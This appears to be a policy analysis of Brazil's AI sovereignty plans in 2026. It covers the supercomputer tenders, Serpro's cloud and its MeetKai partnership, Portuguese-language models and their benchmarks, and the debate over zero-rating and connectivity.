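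The supercomputer purchase is late. Queiroz (2026), in *Compra de supercomputador é adiada e pode avançar durante transição de governo*, reported that the foundation handling it had moved the opening of bids from 8 October to 4 November. On 29 October, the foundation cancelled the November session to revise the technical specifications and set no new date. Queiroz (2026), in *Supercomputador de R$ 1 bilhão da IA brasileira pode ficar para 2027*, explained that bidders will have 35 working days once the revised tender appears, so the choice of supplier will probably slip into 2027. The supplier may then take up to 520 days to deliver, which could push delivery to 2028 or even 2029. Lula's re-election has removed the risk that a new president would drop the project before the contract is signed.

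The government is using the tender to seek control as well as a machine. The tender requires five years of support, training for Brazilian staff and help with a national software stack, the set of programs needed to build and run AI models. The government also cut the weight of price in a bid's score from 30% to 10%, while production in Brazil counts for 20%.

Production in Brazil means that a supplier carries out required manufacturing steps there. Queiroz points out that the AI chips may still come from foreign companies that control their design. A supplier could earn the points by assembling servers in Brazil around imported chips, which would create industrial jobs but leave Brazil just as exposed to an export ban. The software and training requirements would give Brazil more control, because staff who can maintain the system need less from the supplier after the contract ends.

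The tender requires the supplier to provide at least 5% of the machine's chips and storage before the full machine is ready. The supplier may do this remotely, through a cloud service or from its own premises. The tender documents don't clearly require this early capacity to be in Brazil, so the first compute from Brazil's flagship sovereignty project could come from a data centre abroad.

A second supercomputer, planned for Rio de Janeiro, may open before the one in Macaíba. The national research network RNP is planning it with two Chinese companies, Huawei and iFlytek, at a public cost of R$1.276 billion over five years. The government expects it to start operating in July 2027. Jornal de Brasília's *Lula muda planos e deve gastar R$ 2 bi em dois supercomputadores* (2026) describes one machine as American and the other as Chinese, although the Macaíba tender has no winner yet.

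Buying from rival countries is a sensible hedge, because a decision by either the American or the Chinese government would be unlikely to disable both machines. The drawback is that software written for American AI chips often needs substantial changes to run on Huawei's. Brazil could end up needing two sets of specialists and depending on two suppliers, but it would still have an alternative if one withdrew. That fits Mielli's view of autonomy as a matter of degree better than a single large purchase would.

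### Serpro's planned cloud

The Brazilian cloud is at an earlier stage. At the same event in August, Serpro signed a cooperation agreement with the public management ministry, the industrial development agency ABDI and the development bank BNDES to design a project for a Brazilian alternative for storing and processing data, Vilela reported. The aim is to rely less on large foreign providers. Vilela's account includes no opening date, budget or technology supplier.

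Serpro could build the cloud by running a foreign company's cloud software on machines in its own buildings. Serpro's staff would then control physical access and could keep data in Brazil, but they would depend on the foreign company for licences, updates and security fixes. Serpro could instead use open-source software, which gives more control but requires more engineers. Agencies may also miss convenient services that the foreign clouds offer.

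Either version would need imported chips, but the first would be better than renting directly from a foreign cloud if Serpro can keep the system running when the vendor's connection is cut. The contract should require Serpro to test this before agencies move their records to the system.

### Whether Brazil would use what it builds

A country can own every layer of a data centre and still waste its money if too few agencies and companies use it. In the Riyadh session captioned in IGF's *States and Digital Sovereignty* (2024), Korstiaan Wapenaar warned that some data centres built by African states are underused. A state can buy a building and servers fairly quickly, but agencies and companies may prefer the services they already have, or lack the staff to switch.

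Brazil has a bigger economy and research system than most African countries, and the large share of its processing done abroad suggests that there is demand for computing. But that demand is for foreign cloud services, with their familiar tools and support, and users won't automatically switch to a public alternative.

The supercomputer is probably less likely than the cloud to go underused. University researchers seldom have the money to rent thousands of AI chips, so free or cheap access should attract them. The plan to train 5,000 people in five years and a wider network would both add users. Moraes (2026) reported on 1 December, in *MCTI certifica CESAR como Centro Nacional de Supercomputação*, that MCTI had brought CESAR, an innovation centre in Recife, into the national supercomputing system. Still, Brazil would be adding far more capacity than its researchers have ever had, and a queue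 for the old machine doesn't prove that they can use all of the new one.

Idle time would be expensive. The R$959 million purchase costs about R$525,000 a day over the five years of support, before electricity and staff. If researchers used half the capacity, each useful hour would cost twice as much as at full use, and the chips would become outdated just as quickly.

Wapenaar's warning applies most directly to Serpro's cloud, whose customers would be agencies with existing contracts and systems. The government could order them to move, which would fill the servers but might leave the agencies with worse service. Agencies choosing to stay after their first contract would be a better sign of success. Congress seems to have had a similar worry about private data centres, because Redata's domestic supply rule explicitly covers a lack of Brazilian demand.

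### Shared computing across borders

To address the shortage, Steibel argued at the 2025 forum for a global alliance to narrow the gap in compute between countries. On this view, reliable access to computers matters more than owning them. A laboratory that needs a thousand chips for one month a year would leave its own machine idle for the other eleven, but several countries could take turns using a shared one. EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, already works roughly this way. Governments pool money for machines, and researchers apply for time on them.

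Brazil would then risk losing access, just as its neighbours would with a Brazilian machine. A supercomputer in Macaíba would not free Brazil from foreign suppliers, but owning it would give Brazil more time to respond if it lost one. If its chip supplier turned hostile, Brazil could keep using the chips it had for several years while it looked for another supplier, whereas losing access to a shared machine might stop work that day.

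That delay is worth paying for only in some cases. Brazil has good reason to own the machines that hold health records or keep public services running. It has less reason to own enough chips for its largest occasional training run, which could wait a month or move to another country without much harm. Mielli's call for countries to complement one another is compatible with this division. Brazil also plans to share its own capacity, but it will have little to offer until the new machines arrive.

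## Whether Brazilian models will be built and used

New machines will do little for Brazil without data to train models on and people who use the results. In her Riyadh talk, Mielli's warning about AI and inequality was partly about training data, which she said should have social and geographical diversity. (The IGF captions miss the word before "geographical", which was probably "social".) She concluded that control over data is central for countries that "aspire to any degree of self-determination". *Soberania Digital e Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (Belli, Medon and colleagues, 2025) goes further, with a section titled "sovereignty in AI is sovereignty over data".

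Narrow data could widen inequality. A speech recogniser trained mostly on people from São Paulo will probably make more mistakes with a farmer from the interior of Maranhão. If public clinics use it to transcribe consultations, patients who already receive poor care will also have less accurate records.

But this shows that Brazil needs diverse data, not that it must control them. An American company could record speakers all over Brazil and build a speech recogniser that works for everyone. Control matters more for data that nobody can collect from the open web, such as hospital records, because whoever holds them can set the terms of access. For instance, the health ministry could give developers access only if their tools work as well in the North as in the South.

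### What the plan promises

MCTI set a more specific goal in the PBIA, which Valadares lists in his slides as developing language models in Portuguese with national data that cover the country's diversity. Diverse data under Brazilian control would satisfy Mielli's argument, whoever built the model, but the plan commits the government to Brazilian models and sets aside R$1.1 billion for them and their datasets. She seems to have made no public statement specifically about Portuguese-language models, though in Riyadh she listed the programme that would pay for them among the plan's highlights.

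Brazilian training data can still lack diversity. *Manacá-1B* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes a model that LNCC trained entirely on Brazilian Portuguese. About 73% of the text came from the web, 24% from legal and legislative documents and 3% from Wikipedia. Legislators and Wikipedia editors don't write the way most Brazilians talk.

Better material exists, though much of it is scattered or closed. Linguists proposed a national platform for data on Brazil's linguistic diversity, and reviewers approved it on merit, but it got no funding, according to SciELO's *Linguistics for a Brazilian Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Laurent Dardenne, an LNCC researcher, said at a seminar in June 2025 that Brazilian institutions often refuse to share their health datasets, so researchers use data from foreign hospitals (LNCC, *Brazil Debates the Future of Portuguese-Language Artificial Intelligence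 at Seminar*, 2025). Brazil therefore causes some of its own dependence on foreign data, and the government could reduce that part without confronting any foreign company.

### Ways to get a Portuguese model

A developer who wants a model that works well in Brazilian Portuguese has three main options:

| Method | What Brazil controls | What stays in foreign hands |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model from scratch | The training data, the design and the finished model | The chips and much of the training software |
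| Continue training a foreign open-weight model | The added data and the adapted model | The original training data, the licence terms and future versions |
| Adapt a service bought abroad | The instructions and documents added to it | The model, its price and whether it stays available |

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Anyone can download these and run the model on their own machines, and the developer can't switch off a downloaded copy. Open-weight models therefore give Brazil more independence than they may seem to, while a bought service gives it the least. If a ministry builds a benefits assistant on an American company's model and the company withdraws that model, the ministry has to rebuild and retest the assistant.

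Training a model from scratch takes a great deal of text. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its v3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Corrêa, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Tucano 2 Cool*, assembled a Portuguese corpus of about 320 billion tokens, about 2% as much. The planned supercomputer will not close that gap. Continued training partly avoids the problem, because a model that has already learned general skills from other languages needs much less Portuguese text to adapt.

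### The models of 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent models start from a foreign one:

| Model | Developer | Starting point | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manacá-1B (2026) | LNCC | None | 1.72 billion |
| Tucano 2 (2026) | A team based mostly in Bonn | Mostly Qwen, from China's Alibaba | 0.5 to 3.7 billion |
| Sabiá-4 (2026) | Maritaca AI, a Brazilian company | An unnamed general-purpose model | Not published |
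| GAIA (2025) | Federal University of Goiás and partners | Gemma 3, from Google | 4 billion |
| Curió-7B (2025) | Researchers who also worked on Sabiá-4 | Llama 2, from Meta | 7 billion |
| Carcará (2025) | LNCC | DeepSeek v3 | 671 billion |

Manacá-1B is the most Brazilian of these, and one of the smallest. LNCC trained it on two 24-gigabyte graphics cards, using a Japanese group's version of software from the American chip company Nvidia. It correctly predicted the last word of a passage 45.3% of the time, against 31.5% for a model from the first Tucano series. Menezes and colleagues did not compare it with Tucano 2. On multiple-choice reasoning it did little better than guessing, as small models generally do before further training. The team found that a conversion error had cut its last-word score to 25%, because the model had learned only lower-case text and the faulty version passed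 it capitals. A buyer who ran that version would have wrongly concluded that the model was weak.

Tucano's developers have moved away from training everything from scratch. Corrêa and colleagues write that matching the best multilingual models, such as Qwen3, had become increasingly hard, and three of the four base models in the new series build on Qwen. LNCC listed Tucano among its own projects in its account of the seminar, but German public money supports the series.

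The most capable Brazilian model with detailed test results is Sabiá-4. Laitz, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Sabiá-4 Technical Report*, took an existing model and continued its training on Portuguese and Brazilian legal texts, using Google's chips through Google's cloud. They compared it with the leading American models of the time, set to their highest reasoning effort:

| Test | Sabiá-4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
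|---|---|---|---|
| Matching federal laws and excerpts, % correct | 97.4 | 86.3 | 88.6 |
| Thirteen Brazilian multiple-choice exams, % correct | 86.6 | 92.9 | 95.0 |
| Using software tools in Portuguese, % | 72.2 | 85.7 | 90.1 |
| Writing essays and judgments from judges' exams, 0 to 10 | 5.08 | 6.99 | 7.48 |

Sabiá-4 is more accurate than its rivals on Brazilian legislation, but they apply the law better when writing a judgment. Training on local data gave it a much larger advantage in knowledge than in reasoning. It also costs far less to run, which may matter more to a court sorting a million documents. The comparison dates from February 2026, and the American companies have since released stronger models.

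Carcará is harder to classify as a national model. Fábio Porto of LNCC said at the 2025 seminar that it "implements DeepSeek v3" and had scored 81% on a Portuguese benchmark, at the top of the ranking. Four months later, Valadares named Carcará, SoberanIA and Maritaca as national models before a Senate committee, according to Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2025). Carcará is national in that a Brazilian laboratory runs it and can keep sensitive data on its own machines, which fits fairly well with Mielli's argument about controlling data. But Carcará does not fulfil the plan's promise of models trained on national data. So far, only small models like Manacá-1B do so in full.

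### Belli's objection

Even an excellent Brazilian model could go unused, as Belli argued from the audience in Riyadh after Mielli presented the plan. He said that 78% of Brazilians lack meaningful connectivity and mostly use a few apps, mainly Meta's. They rely on these apps because mobile plans don't charge for the data they use, a practice called zero-rating. A customer who has used up the month's data can still open WhatsApp, which includes Meta AI, but can't open a Brazilian chatbot on another site.

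In that case, Belli argued, the government would risk "a lot of public money for nothing". Brazilians would keep using a foreign model and also train it for free. That training bears directly on Mielli's case for data sovereignty, since the conversations of millions of Brazilians would help improve Meta's model instead of a national one.

Belli cited the central bank as an institution that had understood the problem. WhatsApp launched payments in Brazil in June 2020, before Pix was ready, and the bank suspended the service about a week later. Pix launched that November, and the bank authorised transfers through WhatsApp the following March. Belli believes that without the suspension, Brazilians would have adopted WhatsApp's system and Pix would not have succeeded.

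He may be right about the timing, but Pix also had help that no Brazilian language model has. The central bank required large banks to offer Pix, so it reached most customers through apps they already used. The government can't easily suspend Meta AI either, because it is already widely used and no regulator has the authority over chatbots that the central bank has over payments.

Mielli agreed with much of what Belli said. According to the captions, she replied that he knew she was "profoundly and deeply critical of regulating", but she almost certainly said "zero-rating" rather than "regulating", since she had just asked for more regulation. The Coalizão Direitos na Rede, to which she belonged until 2023, campaigned that year against data caps combined with zero-rating. Its *Acesse os fatos* (2023) argues that the practice breaks Brazilian law and has caused concrete harm.

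She then pointed to a separate R$28 billion programme, handled by the communications ministry, for 4G and 5G, main network lines, and connections for schools and health services. She said Brazil couldn't put off building skills and infrastructure for AI until it had solved connectivity, so the two policies had to advance together.

Belli's 78% matches a 2024 study by Cetic.br, NIC.br's research centre, which found that only 22% of Brazilians aged 10 or over had satisfactory connectivity. The other 78% includes people in the middle of the scale as well as those with almost no access, so it overstates how many can reach only Meta's apps. Mielli's R$28 billion matches the amount the government announced in 2023 for digital inclusion in its Growth Acceleration Programme.

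Mielli's reply answers the charge that the government was ignoring connectivity, but not the point about zero-rating, which is more a matter of price than coverage. Someone who lives beside a new 5G mast and runs out of data on the 20th of the month will still have WhatsApp and little else. School connections help pupils while they are at school. More network capacity may eventually make data cheaper, but it gives operators no reason to stop favouring Meta's apps. The government could forbid operators to cut off the rest of the internet when a customer's data run out, or require larger basic allowances. Mielli proposed neither in her reply, although her criticism of zero-rating suggests she would welcome a change in the rules.

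Belli's objection is strongest against a national chatbot for the general public. It is much weaker against a model that transcribes consultations in a clinic or sorts cases in a court, because the clinic or court pays for the connection and chooses the model. Whether the plan's money is wasted therefore depends heavily on the government as a customer.

### AI in the federal government

The government is already a large user of AI. Esther Dweck, the public management minister, said on 23 November 2026 that 78 federal bodies were running more than 300 AI systems, up from 182 in 2025, and that another 600 were in development. Queiroz (2026) reports in *Governo já opera mais de 300 sistemas de IA* that specialised chat services cover 44 public policies and that the government wants 84 by the end of the year. Two more services, ready for launch, will let citizens change official records by talking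 to an AI system. An error in such a service could alter a person's benefit claim rather than only mislead them about it.

The executive as a whole is already using AI systems but still has no general policy for them. Brazil's data protection law and information security standards apply to all of these systems, and Dweck's ministry adopted its own AI policy in April, but in 2025 only 44 bodies had their own guidelines. Dweck announced a policy that will cover risk assessment and supervision, but did not say whether assessments will be compulsory or apply to systems already in use. She also said the chat services had been trained to work "without any error", but gave no accuracy figures.

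Dweck also acknowledged that the government has no complete catalogue of the data it holds, even after years of work on open data. This weakens the practical side of Mielli's argument, because an agency can't check whether training data cover the whole country, or decide who may use them, if it doesn't know the data exist. The government is building a National Data Infrastructure to connect its databases, and a full inventory would be an inexpensive first step.

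Individual agencies are moving faster. Queiroz (2026) reported in *CGU institui política de IA e preserva propriedade das soluções tecnológicas* that the federal comptroller's office, CGU, issued binding AI rules for itself ten days after publishing an audit that found weaknesses in how the federal administration governs AI. Under the rules, CGU will normally own systems developed for it, even with a private partner, which would let it change supplier without losing the system. Existing systems must comply within 180 days.

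It is unclear how many of the 300 systems use Brazilian models. Queiroz (2026) writes in *Soberania digital* that federal bodies get foreign software and AI tools through international online marketplaces, often with Brazilian state companies as intermediaries. Serpro has told the lower house that it has built more than 250 AI solutions and is developing its own language model, according to a Câmara dos Deputados summary. However, Serpro's largest attempt at a "sovereign" AI platform relies on a partner with an American parent company.

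### Serpro's partnership with MeetKai

In 2025 Serpro opened a public call for a private company to develop a national sovereign AI platform and share the revenue. MeetKai Brasil won with 475 points, against 449 for WideLabs, a Brazilian AI company. Rosso (2026) reported the choice in June in *MeetKai Brasil é escolhida pelo Serpro para desenvolver soluções de IA soberana*, and the partners signed a five-year contract on 27 July 2026. Serpro will supply computing capacity and a sales force, while MeetKai will develop the language models.

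WideLabs disputed MeetKai's technical experience and its ability to meet Serpro's sovereignty requirements in a complaint to the Federal Court of Accounts (TCU), which audits public spending. The court's auditors found possible irregularities in 75 of the 85 points MeetKai had received for technical capacity. Some of those points were for certificates issued to its American parent, MeetKai Inc. Another 20 were for staff whose contracts MeetKai had formalised after the call opened, and ten were for quality certifications with no proof that the process had begun in time. Vital do Rêgo, the court's president, suspended the contract on 24 September, and the full court unanimously upheld the suspension on 30 September.

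MeetKai's lawyers appealed on 8 October. They argued that the parent's know-how had been formally incorporated into the Brazilian company and that Serpro's technical committee had examined and accepted the evidence. *MeetKai contesta suspensão de IA soberana e destaca transferência de tecnologia* (Queiroz, 2026) reports that Brazilian partners hold 50.0001% of the company and MeetKai Inc. holds the rest. The lawyers also said that MeetKai would still have won without the ten certification points. That is correct, but if MeetKai also lost the 20 points for staff, it would have 445, four fewer than WideLabs.

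Part of the defence is that MeetKai has promised Serpro an irrevocable, royalty-free licence that would outlast the partnership. MeetKai also says it has already transferred its Portuguese source code by public deed. Queiroz notes that the documents he examined did not include the deed or the full list of assets, and that the contract treats MeetKai's existing technology differently from what the partners develop together. If Serpro gets the code, the trained parameters and the right to modify both, its engineers could keep the platform running without MeetKai, but a licence alone would be much less useful for this.

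On 2 December the court lifted the suspension, again unanimously. Correio Braziliense's *TCU libera parceria entre Serpro e MeetKai para criar platafora IA Soberana* (2026) reports that the contract can go ahead, but the court will continue to investigate the selection as a priority. Queiroz's *TCU libera acordo do Serpro com a MeetKai para IA soberana* (2026) explains that do Rêgo saw no risk of irreversible damage at this stage, because the contract guarantees MeetKai no public money and Serpro can leave without cost until it signs customers. If the court annuls the contract, the partners will bear their own losses, and Serpro could offer the project to WideLabs.

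Do Rêgo left open whether the platform would be sovereign. He cited the CLOUD Act, and the auditors want to know how much MeetKai depends on foreign models and infrastructure. Hosting the platform in Serpro's own data centres would help, but only if MeetKai's American parent has no access to the data.

Replacing MeetKai with WideLabs would not obviously solve this problem. WideLabs supplies models for Helô, the social security institute's assistant, but it uses the cloud of Oracle, an American company, and sells its Amazônia IA model through Oracle's marketplace, as Queiroz reports in *WideLabs questiona IA soberana do Serpro, mas usa parceria com Oracle*. Serpro's way of choosing partners has also drawn criticism. Queiroz (2026) reports in *CGU manda Serpro rever modelo usado em 93% dos investimentos em inovação* that in September CGU told Serpro to correct the legal basis of the partnership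 model behind 93.4% of its 2024 innovation investment. The MeetKai contract came later, but it is also a joint "business opportunity", so the criticism may apply to it.

The partners expect modest use at first. Their preliminary estimate is R$31.4 million in revenue over five years, or about R$6.3 million a year, yet MeetKai's lawyers speak of R$100 million in private investment. Either the company expects much larger sales later or one of the figures is unreliable. The partners can't sell anything until they approve a business plan with the final design, a list of all third-party licences and a technical check of the sovereignty controls. Serpro should be able to tell from the licence list whether its national platform runs on a foreign model.
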